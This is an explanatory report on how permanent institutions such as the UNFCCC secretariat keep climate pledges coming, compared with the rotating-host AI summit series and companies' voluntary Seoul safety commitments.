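# Permanent climate institutions and rotating AI summit hosts: what keeps voluntary pledges coming

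## What is a pledge cycle, and why might it need a permanent home?

Under pledge-and-review, each participant sets its own promise and others then examine what it did. Governments use this approach when they want to act on a shared problem but cannot agree on who should do how much. Its best-known use is the Paris Agreement of 2015, the climate treaty under which each country writes its own plan for limiting greenhouse gas emissions and renews it every five years. A group of AI companies has worked under a looser version since May 2024, when they made voluntary safety promises at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul.

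A pledge cycle is one full round of pledge-and-review. It has four steps: a participant makes a promise, somebody records it, somebody reviews what the participant did, and the participant makes a new promise. The participant has the time between the recording and the review to do the work. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (2023) describes the Paris system in much the same order, with a new pledge every five years, a period of implementation, and then a review by technical experts.

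*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) names three things the review should reveal: whether similar countries are making comparable pledges, whether all the pledges together would reach the common goal, and whether countries then do what they said. A reviewer can check delivery one country at a time, but comparing pledges and adding them up is harder because somebody first has to collect them all in a form that allows both.

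A permanent home is a standing arrangement that keeps the cycle running whoever hosts the next meeting. The obvious candidate is a secretariat, the permanent staff that serves a treaty or a series of meetings. A lighter arrangement might be enough, such as a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts coordinate the series among themselves without an office of their own.

### The climate talks

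Pledge-and-review predates the first climate treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Japan submitted an informal paper on the idea in June 1991, during the treaty negotiations in Geneva (UNFCCC, *Set of informal papers provided by delegations*, 1991). *Evolution of the International Climate Effort* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2014) finds two competing models in the convention. Article 4.1 requires every country to develop national policies and report on them, which is a version of pledge-and-review. Article 4.2 gave developed countries a common, non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The convention also created a secretariat, which organises the Conference of the Parties (COP), the yearly meeting of the countries that joined.

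At the first COP, the parties decided that the 1990 aim was inadequate and set out to negotiate assigned targets. They adopted the Kyoto Protocol on 11 December 1997, after a final session that ran overnight (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 1–11 December 1997*, 1997). The protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent from 1990 levels (Falkner, *The Paris Agreement and the new logic of international climate politics*, 2016) and exempted developing countries.

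Kyoto struggled to keep countries in. The United States refused to ratify, Canada withdrew, and Japan and Russia declined a second set of targets. According to Bodansky and Diringer, the states that accepted first-round targets produced about a quarter of global emissions, and those that accepted second-round targets only 14 per cent. Keohane and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Paris*, attribute this to negotiators setting precise targets with little input from domestic politics, which several governments then could not or would not meet. Falkner puts more weight on the bargaining, arguing that binding targets turned each new round into a fight over shares of the burden. The two explanations are largely compatible, since a government that expects trouble at home will fight harder over its share.

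The change came at Copenhagen in December 2009, when a small group of leaders wrote the Copenhagen Accord after two weeks of fruitless negotiation over a successor to Kyoto. Under the Accord, each country would name its own target or actions. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, from the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American non-profit, notes that the conference never formally adopted it. The draft text, the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), ends with two empty tables, one for developed countries' targets and one for developing countries' actions. Countries had until 31 January 2010, about six weeks, to send their entries to the secretariat, which would compile them.

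So the leaders could improvise a pledge system in a few days and leave the paperwork to an existing office. More than 90 countries, including all the major economies, made quantified pledges under the Accord and the agreements that followed at Cancún in 2010.

The Paris process built on this when a 2013 COP decision invited every country to submit an intended contribution before the 2015 conference, in whatever format and detail it chose. Keohane and Oppenheimer report that by 15 December 2015, 160 submissions covered 187 countries and 95 per cent of global emissions. They think the incentives had reversed since Kyoto, because countries that had once risked embarrassment by accepting a target they might miss now risked it by submitting nothing. The Paris Agreement, which 195 countries reached on 12 December 2015, turned these one-off submissions into nationally determined contributions (NDCs)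 that countries must keep renewing.

### The AI summits

The AI summits began in November 2023, when the British government invited 27 countries and the European Union to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The meeting was not based on a treaty and did not create a permanent office. The first company pledges came at the second summit, which South Korea and the United Kingdom organised together in May 2024. Companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Among other things, they agreed to come to the next summit, in Paris, with plans for managing severe risks. AI companies had already made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023, but the summits became a main source of such promises, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the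 White House?* (2025).

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how the series runs. Henry de Zoete, one of the main co-authors, had led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit, so the memo is partly an insider's view, and a friendly one. Countries normally sign a treaty or agreement that creates an organisation, whose secretariat then convenes the meetings, as with the UNFCCC. The memo describes the AI summits as taking a "reverse" path, in which the meetings came first and any permanent structure would have to grow out of them. It counts this as a strength in the early years, because the series cost little to start and attracted heads of government, since each host could shape the event. But negotiations may be harder later if countries decide they want a secretariat.

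The AI summits do not yet have a permanent home. *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that in July 2026 hosts still drove the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc, though governments had announced hosts through 2028. Membership is not fixed either. In a table of international AI rules, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the summits' participants as "variable", whereas the UNFCCC has 198 parties. The United Nations' own AI dialogue looks more like the climate model, with a joint secretariat and a next meeting in New York in May 2027, according to a June notice (UN, 2026).

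### What a home does

A permanent home has five tasks: setting the next date, providing a fallback venue, carrying over the agenda, keeping a register of pledges, and staffing the review.

The date matters because a pledge cycle depends on deadlines. In *Country-to-Country Review under the Next Climate Treaty*, Hale and Harris (2014) compared five international review systems, in fields from human rights to labour standards, and concluded that review bodies that meet too irregularly are ineffective. Before the Paris AI summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wrote in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* that success would depend on three outcomes, one of which was securing the future of the summit series, a goal nobody sets for a COP.

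A pledge deadline needs a fallback venue because the host may be unable to hold the meeting. A host government can lose an election, run short of money or quarrel with the countries it meant to invite, and if only the host can convene the meeting, the deadline lapses too. Velasco and colleagues warn that the AI series relies heavily on its hosts' ability to organise complex events quickly. They set out four ways of choosing hosts (rotation, bidding, regional turns and joint hosting). Joint hosting comes nearest to a fallback, since one partner might carry on if the other dropped out.

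The meeting then has to return to the old promises. A host that writes its agenda from scratch can leave them out simply because it cares more about something else. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* lists this among the drawbacks of host-led agendas, since topics shift from year to year and continuing work suffers if the new host does not make it a priority. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes a similar shift in 2025, when, in its view, the Paris summit gave up the caution of the earlier meetings for boosterism.

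A register records what each participant promised, in what words and by when. It also needs a common format, which the first climate pledges lacked. According to Bodansky and Diringer, these Copenhagen pledges were hard to evaluate and compare because countries had taken different approaches and disclosed too little. Without permanent staff, even the basic record is at risk. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* lists irregular record-keeping and lost knowledge as drawbacks of leaving coordination to whichever government is host.

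Review takes the most labour. Under the Universal Periodic Review, in which countries examine one another's human rights records, each country's turn involves a national report of about 20 pages, a digest of UN documents of up to 10, another 10 from outside groups, and in the original design three hours of discussion. Somebody has to compile and read all that. Hale and Harris report that this system was created partly because the follow-up procedures of an older UN system, the Human Rights Committee, were too poorly resourced to be effective. A permanent office does not guarantee effective review either. *Beyond Pledge and Review* questions whether the UNFCCC secretariat has the capacity for the reviews the Paris Agreement requires, and points out that the agreement rules out any verdict on whether a single country's pledge is adequate.

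### One promise, followed twice

Suppose Larkfield, a fictional AI company, promises at a summit in May that "by the next summit" it will publish a report on how it tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge.

In a series with a permanent home, staff have already set the next summit for 3 June of the following year, so the promise has a deadline from the day Larkfield makes it. When they enter it in the register, they call the company to ask whether "its models" means all of them or only those on sale, and Larkfield says all of them. In January the host government falls, and its successor has no interest in summits. The meeting moves to the fallback venue and keeps its date. Pledges falling due are a standing agenda item. Two reviewers read the report in May and find that it leaves out a model the company uses only in-house. They publish the finding, and at the summit Larkfield responds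 to it and promises to cover the in-house model within a year.

Without a permanent home, the summit closes in May with no government having offered to host another, so "by the next summit" refers to no particular date. The executive who made the promise leaves in October. The following spring, a government announces a meeting on AI and jobs, under a new name, for the autumn. Larkfield could reasonably think this isn't the next summit, but it publishes its report that summer anyway, again without the in-house model. Nobody settled what "its models" meant, so nobody can say whether the company kept its word. The jobs meeting has no session in which to ask, and nobody invites Larkfield to make another pledge.

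Larkfield wrote the same report both times and never set out to cheat. When the cycle had a permanent home, the gap in the report was noticed, which led to a new promise. Keohane and Oppenheimer warn that a pledge system without transparency will see "unobserved reneging". That is surely a danger, but a cycle can also stop even if nobody reneges.

Outsiders can do part of this work. Researchers can record what companies promised and check whether they did it, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did for the American pledges. But they cannot set a summit date or add an item to its agenda, and no company has to answer them. The real Seoul commitments did start out better placed than Larkfield's, because the companies knew that the next summit would be in Paris.

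### Survival and ambition

It is possible for pledges to keep coming without getting any better, so a pledge series has to pass two tests. Survival is whether pledges keep coming, cycle after cycle, from the participants who matter. Ambition is whether the pledges grow stronger. (Whether participants keep their promises is a separate matter, which the review is supposed to settle.)

Early climate agreements secured either rigorous targets or wide participation, but not both. Kyoto's targets were rigorous, and the group of countries willing to accept them shrank. Every major economy made pledges at Copenhagen, but these fell well short of what was needed to limit warming to 2°C. The submissions for Paris had wider coverage still, yet the UNFCCC secretariat calculated that they would lead to 2.7°C of warming even if every country fully kept its promises, a figure that Falkner cites as a reason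 for caution. Undemanding pledges can keep participants who would otherwise leave, but the series may then continue for years with little effect. Keohane and Oppenheimer describe a bad outcome in which poorer countries pretend to fight climate change and rich countries pretend to pay them for it.

A permanent home should keep pledges coming more reliably than it makes them ambitious. A fixed date, a venue and an inherited agenda ensure that somebody asks participants for the next pledge. A register and a review can expose a weak pledge, but that helps only if somebody cares. Keohane and Oppenheimer argue that this depends mostly on domestic politics, where groups that want action can use an international promise to put pressure on their own government. Something similar may happen on a smaller scale inside companies, since Velasco and colleagues say that the AI summits gave safety teams there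 more influence.

### States and companies

The two cases differ mainly in who makes the pledges. States bound by a treaty make the climate pledges, while companies that belong to no treaty make the AI safety pledges.

Under the Paris Agreement, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive NDCs, but, as Keohane and Oppenheimer stress, parties have no binding duty to carry them out. The law directly supports continued pledging and leaves delivery to pressure. No comparable rule obliges an AI company to make a second promise once the first has expired. This complicates any lesson from the climate talks, because if NDCs keep arriving, the legal duty may be as much the reason as the office that collects them. Giving the AI summits a secretariat would provide such an office without creating a legal duty to keep pledging.

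In another respect, AI companies are easier to hold to their word than states, because every company answers to at least one government that can pass laws, while no world government can compel a state to cut its emissions. There are also only a handful of leading developers, so a register of their promises would be short. Some pledges may also lead to regulation. Velasco and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on the summit commitments. If legislation replaced the pledges entirely, the summit series would stop producing them, and in the record that would look the same as a failure to survive.

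## How do the climate institutions bring pledges round every five years?

A legal duty to keep pledging does not settle practical matters such as when a pledge is due, where a government sends it and who reads it. For climate pledges, these are set by the 1992 convention, the Paris Agreement, the decisions governments take at each COP, and draft rules of procedure that governments have applied since 1995 without ever adopting them. Many of these rules are defaults, which apply unless the parties agree on something else. Defaults matter because nearly 200 governments decide by consensus and often fail to reach it.

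### The secretariat

The founding treaty, the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, creates the secretariat in Article 8 and gives it mostly clerical functions. Staff arrange the COP's sessions, compile and pass on governments' reports, help developing countries with their reporting on request, and coordinate with other international offices. The COP can also give them further work. Under Article 17, the Paris Agreement uses the same secretariat, so the new pledge system was not delayed by the need to set one up.

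The office is in Bonn, and its staff are UN civil servants, who may not seek or accept instructions from any government, according to the UNFCCC's handbook for the people who chair the talks, the *Presiding Officers' Guide* (2025). Abnett's *Countries agree 10% increase for UN climate budget* reports that in June 2025 governments agreed on a core budget of 81.5 million euros for 2026 and 2027, up 10 per cent on the previous two years. That implies a core budget of about 74 million for 2024 and 2025. Total spending in those years was 227.2 million, according to a UNFCCC budget report (2026), so roughly two-thirds of the money came from outside the core budget. UN auditors have criticised this dependence on outside money.

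The staff mostly produce documents and organize meetings. For 2025, the UNFCCC reports some 340 official documents and seven meetings of the Bureau, a group of 11 officials from national delegations who advise the COP president. That May, staff also ran an "NDC clinic" in Panama, with partners including two UN agencies, to help government officials carry out their pledges.

Article 8 does not give the secretariat's staff the power to judge a country's pledge, so they cannot tell a government that its target is too low or ask for a better one. Staff help the chairs draft negotiating texts, but according to the UNFCCC guide, these are never presented as the secretariat's own. These limits are probably part of the reason governments accept the office, since a government that would never let outsiders grade its climate policy may still be willing to submit it to an office that cannot grade it.

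### What each country owes

Article 4.9 of the Paris Agreement sets the central duty, which is that each party "shall communicate a nationally determined contribution every five years" (UNFCCC, *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session*, 2016). Under Article 4.3, each new contribution "will represent a progression" beyond the current one and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition".

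The Paris Agreement says that each country "shall" submit a pledge every five years and that each new pledge "will" go further than the last. Treaty lawyers generally read "shall" as creating an obligation and "will" as stating an expectation. A country that submits nothing therefore breaches the Agreement, while one that submits a weak target probably does not. No official body decides whether a pledge meets that expectation. Each country explains why it considers its own pledge fair and ambitious.

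The parties also had to put every country on the same five-year schedule, because the pledges submitted before the Paris conference had different end dates, some 2025 and others 2030. The decision adopting the Agreement asked countries with 2025 pledges for a new NDC by 2020, and countries with 2030 pledges for a new or updated one by the same year. Both groups were to continue every five years after that. The decision also counted a country's earlier submission as its first NDC when it joined, unless the country chose otherwise, so governments could enter the cycle without writing anything new.

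In 2021 the parties encouraged, but did not require, common end dates for NDCs. Those submitted in 2025 should run to 2035, and those submitted in 2030 should run to 2040. Each pledge therefore ends ten years after it is due and overlaps with the next for five. A government that is late with its 2030 submission has not dropped out, because it still has a target for 2035.

Governments can improve a pledge between rounds. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its NDC at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition".

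The form of an NDC is looser than its timing. C2ES's *Features and Normative Requirements for Nationally Determined Contributions* sets out the information that countries must now supply:

- the reference point for the target, such as a base year
- the period it covers
- the sectors and gases it includes
- how the government prepared it
- the assumptions and methods behind the numbers
- why the country considers it fair and ambitious
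- how it contributes to the convention's objective

In 2015 this was a list of things an NDC "may include". In 2018 the parties made each applicable item compulsory from a country's second NDC onwards. This deals with part of the problem Bodansky and Diringer found in the Copenhagen pledges, since a reader can at least see what a target means.

The Paris Agreement allows different kinds of targets. Developed countries "should" set absolute targets for their whole economies, others should move towards them over time, and the poorest countries and small island states may submit strategies and plans instead. The Paris decision also called for guidance on the "features" of NDCs, but negotiators, who had not defined the term, could not agree on any and put the matter off until 2024. In June 2024, C2ES found that 66 per cent of current NDCs covered all sectors and only 44 per cent included all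 greenhouse gases in an economy-wide target.

### The deadline, the registry and the synthesis report

Under the Paris decision, parties must submit their NDCs "at least 9 to 12 months in advance of the relevant session". The phrase is odd, because a minimum cannot sensibly be a range, and in practice nine months is the limit that counts. For the 2025 round, the relevant session was the November conference in Belém, Brazil, which made 10 February the due date. (Most countries missed it.)

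The deadline falls before the conference so that other governments can study the new pledges and the secretariat can compile them. In principle, a government could also compare its pledge with the others and strengthen it before the conference opens.

Pledges go into a public registry, which the secretariat must maintain under Article 4.12. The Paris conference told the secretariat to put up an interim version in the first half of 2016, before negotiators had settled the registry's rules. The registry holds what each government submitted, and the Agreement gives the secretariat no power to reject a pledge for being weak or vague. The registry is useful because it is official. If a country has no current NDC in it, nobody has to argue about whether a minister's speech or a press release should count as one.

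In the synthesis report, the secretariat tries to add up the pledges. The decision that adopted the Paris Agreement used the findings of the first report, from 2015. In that decision, the parties noted "with concern" that emissions under the pledges were projected to reach 55 gigatonnes in 2030, when holding warming below 2°C would mean cutting them to 40. In 2021 the parties asked the secretariat for a new edition every year.

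The UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covers the 64 new NDCs in the registry by the end of September. It estimates the countries' combined emissions in 2035 and compares their new pledges with their old ones. For example, 89 per cent of the countries had economy-wide targets, up from 81 per cent. But the report presents results for all the countries "taken together", so readers learn that 11 per cent lacked such a target without learning which ones. Anyone who wants names has to read the NDCs in the registry one by one. This tedious work falls to researchers and campaigners, who can name countries without any government's consent.

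The report also depends on countries submitting their pledges on time. The 64 that did so produced only about 30 per cent of global emissions in 2019, too small a share for the staff to draw conclusions about the world as a whole.

### The stocktake and the reviews

The broadest review is the global stocktake. Article 14 requires the parties to assess their "collective progress" every five years, starting in 2023, "unless otherwise decided". Because the assessment is collective, the parties can conclude that progress is too slow without naming the governments responsible.

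C2ES's *Negotiations on the Global Stocktake* (2025) divides the stocktake into three parts. The organisers first gather information, including countries' reports and scientific findings. Experts and government delegates then discuss it in a technical assessment, which took three rounds of dialogue in the first stocktake. Finally, the parties negotiate a political outcome. The first outcome, agreed at the Dubai conference in December 2023, called on countries to contribute to tripling renewable energy capacity, doubling energy efficiency and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems.

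Under Article 14.3, this outcome "shall inform" the next round of NDCs, but "in a nationally determined manner". A government must consider the stocktake but can decide for itself how to respond. In the 2025 synthesis report, 88 per cent of the countries stated that the stocktake had informed their new NDCs, and 80 per cent explained how. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments are required to explain how the stocktake informed their pledges, and the countries that submitted early were probably among the more conscientious. The figures do show that the stocktake reaches the officials who write the pledges, but it is harder to tell whether it changes the targets.

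Governments have argued over how closely to follow up the stocktake between rounds. The Dubai outcome created a dialogue on implementing the stocktake, due to start in 2024, but by September 2025 the dialogue had not begun. Some countries wanted it to deal only with finance, and others wanted it to cover everything. Part of the resistance came from countries that feared an annual "mini-stocktake", which they had never agreed to. The parties had also failed to agree on changes to the second stocktake. This did limited harm because, as C2ES points out, the second stocktake would begin in 2026 regardless and the rules adopted in 2018 would still apply.

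Individual countries face a separate review under Article 13. Each reports regularly on its emissions and on progress towards its NDC, and a team of technical experts examines the report. The experts consider whether the country is implementing and achieving its pledge, check that its information follows the common guidelines, and point out where it could improve. The country then discusses its progress with other governments. The process must be "non-intrusive, non-punitive" and respectful of sovereignty, and the experts may not assess whether the target is adequate.

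The synthesis report and the stocktake cover the sum of the pledges, and the expert review covers delivery. Nobody in the official system is responsible for comparing similar countries' pledges and asking why they differ, which Barrett and Dannenberg also wanted from a review. That may well be the most uncomfortable comparison for a government deciding how much effort to promise.

### When an NDC is missing

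Article 15 creates a compliance committee of experts, which must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The UNFCCC records three meetings of the committee in 2025.

Decision 20/CMA.1, which the parties adopted in Katowice, Poland, in 2018, sets out the committee's powers over a missing NDC. If the registry shows that a country has not communicated or maintained an NDC, the committee takes up the case without needing a complaint from another government. It can discuss the difficulty with the country, help it approach sources of money or technical support, and recommend that it draw up an action plan. It can also issue a finding of fact, a formal statement that the NDC is missing. It cannot fine the country or suspend its rights, and the rules bar it from considering an NDC's content.

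These measures are mild, but they fit the likely reasons for a late pledge. A small country with three climate officials may be late because it lacks the people to write an NDC, and an offer of help could well produce one. A large country that has decided not to pledge is unlikely to change course because of a finding of fact. Still, when a country submits nothing, the committee sends a letter and opens a case file, whoever is hosting the COP that year.

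### A conference every year

The convention requires the COP to meet annually unless the parties decide otherwise. Under Rule 4 of the draft rules in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), each COP sets the date and length of the next one. The COP also serves as the Paris Agreement's governing meeting, so countries do not need a separate event to receive NDCs or conclude a stocktake. A COP has met every year since 1995 except 2020, because of the pandemic.

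Under Rule 22, the presidency "normally" rotates among five regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. The venue tends to rotate with it because the country that presides usually also hosts.

Under Rule 3, COP sessions take place "at the seat of the secretariat", in Bonn, unless the COP decides otherwise or the secretariat makes other arrangements with the parties. In practice, the COP usually meets elsewhere, in cities such as Dubai or Belém, but the rule gives it a venue if no country offers to host. Bonn is also a practical choice because the COP's two permanent subsidiary bodies, where much of the detailed negotiation happens, usually meet there in the middle of each year.

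The presidency has a similar safeguard, so someone always has the authority to call the COP to order. Officers stay in post until the next session elects their successors, and the outgoing president opens that session and chairs it until the new president takes over. If an officer resigns, their country names a replacement.

The host country has less control over the agenda than over the venue. The secretariat drafts the agenda in agreement with the president, but Rule 10 prescribes much of the content: items arising from the convention, items an earlier session decided to include, unfinished business, and anything a party proposes in time. The draft goes out at least six weeks before the session. Countries must then adopt it by consensus, and they sometimes argue over it for days.

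A host is free to add events around the formal talks. Brazil held its own leaders' summit before the Belém conference. It also launched a "Global Ethical Stocktake", but two months before the conference C2ES could not say whether any formal process would take up the results. A host's favourite project can easily be dropped after its year in charge, while the pledge cycle continues.

In 1995 the parties agreed on almost all of these rules, but not on Rule 42, which covers voting. One version would allow a two-thirds majority as a last resort, and the other would require consensus on everything of substance except money. Because the parties could not choose, they never adopted the rules. At each COP they agree to apply them without Rule 42, so nearly every decision needs consensus.

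Consensus makes the cycle hard to strengthen but also hard to stop. One determined country can hold up new guidance, as the long argument over the features of NDCs suggests. But cancelling the 2028 stocktake would require the parties to agree, and any country that wanted to keep it could object. The weak point is the draft rules, which each COP has to agree to apply again, as every COP so far has done.

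### How Rule 16 works

Under Rule 16, any agenda item that a COP has not finished is included "automatically in the agenda of the next ordinary session", unless the COP decides otherwise. Nobody has to propose the item again, and the next host alone cannot drop it.

The rule preserves the subject under negotiation but not the work done on it. Suppose negotiators spend two weeks on the rules for a report and produce four pages of draft text, with square brackets around the parts still in dispute, but reach no final agreement. The UNFCCC guide advises the chairs to seek "procedural conclusions", a short agreement stating when talks will resume and which text they will start from. A footnote usually links to the draft, so the next session can start from those four pages.

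If the negotiators cannot agree even on procedural conclusions, Rule 16 applies. The item returns the following year, but talks start from scratch and nobody has to accept the old draft as a basis. A country that dislikes the direction of a text therefore has a reason to refuse procedural conclusions. The guide urges chairs who expect this to consult the president before the talks collapse. It also warns that procedural conclusions without a reference to a text have the same practical effect as Rule 16, though chairs tend to prefer them because they look more constructive.

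The talks in Bonn on changing the second stocktake took the better route in June 2025. Negotiators remained far apart, but they agreed to record their differences in an informal note that would serve as the basis for further talks in Belém.

Rule 16 matters less for the pledges themselves than for the rules around them, because the treaty requires countries to submit an NDC every five years regardless of what is on the agenda.

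### One turn of the cycle, 2023 to 2030

Imagine a country that already has a target for 2030. In December 2023, the first stocktake ends in Dubai with a call for more renewable energy. In June 2024, the country's officials go to Bonn, where countries discuss how they are using the stocktake. Its new NDC, with a target for 2035, is due by 10 February 2025, about 14 months after the stocktake ended.

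The country submits its nationally determined contribution (NDC) on time, and the secretariat enters it in the registry. The synthesis report, published in the autumn, includes the country's figures only in its totals. The parties have the report when they meet in Belém in November. The government then has to cut emissions. As it does, it reports on its progress, and technical experts review the reports.

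Information-gathering for the second stocktake starts at the November 2026 conference, and the parties conclude the stocktake in 2028. By then, a country that pledged in 2025 will have been working on its pledge for about three years, long enough to show whether its emissions are falling as planned. Its next pledge, with a target for 2040, is due nine to 12 months before the conference at the end of 2030, which means between November 2029 and February 2030 if that conference meets in November.

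The schedule gives governments time to prepare, but it is slow. If the 2028 stocktake finds that the 2025 pledges were too weak, countries do not have to respond until about 2030, although they may do so sooner. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, expects to finish its next full assessment in late 2029, too late for the 2028 stocktake and only months before the new pledges are due. Some countries have proposed inviting the panel to align its work with the stocktake, but they had not persuaded the others by September 2025.

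### Who performs the five tasks

The table counts the draft rules as custom, because the parties apply them without having adopted them.

| Task | What performs it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the next date | Treaty text, with custom for the details | The convention requires a yearly COP, and the Paris Agreement sets the five-year rhythm of NDCs and stocktakes. Each COP picks the dates of the next under Rule 4. |
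| Providing a fallback venue | Custom | Rule 3 makes the secretariat's seat, Bonn, the default. |
| Carrying over the agenda | Custom and staff | Rules 10 and 16 bring back earlier and unfinished items. Staff draft the agenda in agreement with the president. |
| Keeping a register of pledges | Treaty text and staff | Article 4.12 requires a public registry. Staff maintain it and compile the synthesis report. |
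| Staffing the review | Treaty text and staff, with outside experts | Articles 13 to 15 create the expert review, the stocktake and the compliance committee. Staff support all three but may not judge a pledge. |

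## Have climate pledges arrived on time and grown stronger?

Most countries miss the deadline for a new climate pledge, but most of those submit one later. Carbon Brief's news article *UNEP* (2025) reports that 95 per cent missed the deadline of 10 February 2025, so only about ten of the Paris Agreement's 195 parties submitted on time. Twenty-one months later, 167 parties had submitted.

### The 2025 round

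By 19 June 2025 the secretariat had received new or updated NDCs from 28 parties, 23 of them with a target for 2035, according to UNFCCC's *Second annual global stocktake dialogue* (2025). The October synthesis report covered the 64 NDCs that had arrived by the end of September, which did not include those of most of the largest emitters. National Herald's *UN warns progress too slow to avert worst climate impacts* lists China, India, the European Union, Indonesia, Iran and Saudi Arabia as missing when the report came out.

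Those 64 pledges covered about 30 per cent of global emissions. Carbon Brief's figure for roughly the same date is 63 per cent, about twice as high, because it includes countries that had only announced a pledge. China, for example, had announced its 2035 target in September but had not yet filed it.

Submissions then rose sharply in November, the month of the Belém conference, when 53 parties submitted NDCs. These parties submitted only 26 separate documents, because the European Union and its 27 member states share one NDC but count as 28 parties. UNDP, the UN's development agency, counted 128 parties that had submitted by 31 December, accounting for about 78 per cent of global emissions.

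At the end of 2025, India and Argentina were the only members of the G20 group of large economies without a new NDC, and Iran had not submitted one either. India was by far the largest emitter of the three. UNDP had expected more than 50 other parties to submit at Belém, but they put it off until 2026 for "both political and operational reasons".

Late pledges kept arriving through 2026. The secretariat had pledges from 154 countries by August, 163 by 9 November and 167 by 18 November, which left fewer than 30 parties still to submit. The last two counts come from successive versions of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments discussed at that year's conference in Antalya, Turkey, and failed to adopt. In the draft, negotiators commended the 167 and urged the others to submit their pledges soon, without naming them.

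### Deadline or conference?

Between the February deadline and mid-June, about four NDCs arrived a month. Over the summer the rate rose to about 11 a month. October and December together brought only about 11, while November alone brought 53, or 26 if the EU is counted once. The rate rose as the conference approached and fell sharply afterward. If the formal deadline had driven submissions, they should have peaked around February, with some latecomers after that.

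The summer rise came about because governments that had missed the deadline had a new date to aim for. Simon Stiell, who heads the secretariat, had asked them to submit by September so that staff could include their pledges in the synthesis report, and the UN held a climate summit in New York that month.

Governments owed new or updated pledges in 2020, but the pandemic delayed the Glasgow conference from November 2020 to November 2021. The gap allows a rough check on whether pledges follow the deadline or the conference. The secretariat had counted pledges from 75 parties by the end of 2020, 113 by the end of July 2021, 143 by 12 October and 151 by 2 November, just after the conference opened. About half of these parties therefore submitted theirs in the year after the deadline, as the postponed conference drew near.

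The other half arrived in 2020, at least ten months before the conference, so the calendar deadline probably had some effect of its own. But many of these pledges came in December 2020, when Britain and the UN held an online summit where leaders were expected to announce something new. (The EU's joint pledge also came that month and again counts as 28 parties.) In both rounds, nearly every large batch of NDCs seems to have arrived shortly before a meeting.

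But some conferences prompt fewer pledges than others. Only four parties submitted between 9 and 18 November 2026, while the Antalya conference was under way. By then, most of the governments that could easily be embarrassed into submitting had done so, and the pledges were not due for Antalya. Governments seem to respond to a particular conference at which they will look conspicuous without a pledge.

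A pledge that arrives in the week of the conference leaves other governments no time to study it. But the pledges that missed the 2025 synthesis report went into the 2026 one, whereas a one-off review would have left them out.

The climate pledge cycle has clearly survived, though pledges have come late. Participation has not declined from one round to the next. About 21 months after each round's nine-month deadline, 151 parties had submitted pledges in the earlier round and 167 in the later one, even though the United States had left the Agreement by then.

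### Small steps in the new pledges

The new pledges from the 64 countries in the October 2025 report go modestly further than their old ones. If these countries keep their promises, they will together emit 17 per cent less in 2035 than in 2019, according to the UNFCCC. That is only 6 per cent below the level they had already promised for 2030, so their earlier pledges covered most of the cut. Carbon Brief reports that by September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1 per cent of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets.

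The 2026 synthesis report came closer to a global figure because it covered 154 countries that produce 71 per cent of the world's emissions. The pledges would cut global emissions by 6 per cent between 2019 and 2035, or by 9 per cent if countries also met their conditional targets, which usually depend on foreign money. Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), a news agency report, compares these cuts with those that scientists on the UN's climate panel consider necessary, which are 60 per cent for a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C and 37 per cent for staying below 2°C.

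A year earlier, the UN had estimated a 10 per cent cut. The expected cut has since shrunk, even though 90 more countries submitted pledges. The American withdrawal explains part of the change. The 2025 estimate also relied on modelling for the many pledges that had not arrived. Still, this is a clear case of participation rising while ambition fell.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assesses the pledges separately in its yearly Emissions Gap Report. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the main result of the October 2026 edition is that the pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, when a 45 per cent cut is needed. This looks better than the secretariat's estimate of a 6 per cent cut when 60 per cent is needed, partly because UNEP measures from 2025 rather than 2019, and emissions grew in between.

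The other reason is that UNEP changed the goal it measures against. It concluded that the world can no longer keep to 1.5°C without a substantial overshoot, so it now uses a path on which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The gap between that path and the pledges, including conditional ones, is 16 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2035. For comparison, the world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Measured against the old path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes, according to the summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Readers who look only at the size of the gap might mistake the change for progress.

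### Warming before and after Paris

Before the Paris Agreement, some projections put warming at more than 4°C by 2100. Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action* reports that UNEP, in its 2026 report, expects 2.6°C if countries deliver their pledges in full and 2.8°C on current policies. The table compares these figures with those from UNEP's two previous reports and the latest from Climate Action Tracker, an independent research project that rates governments' climate policies.

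| Assessment | Warming by 2100 if countries meet their pledges | Warming by 2100 on current policies |
|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

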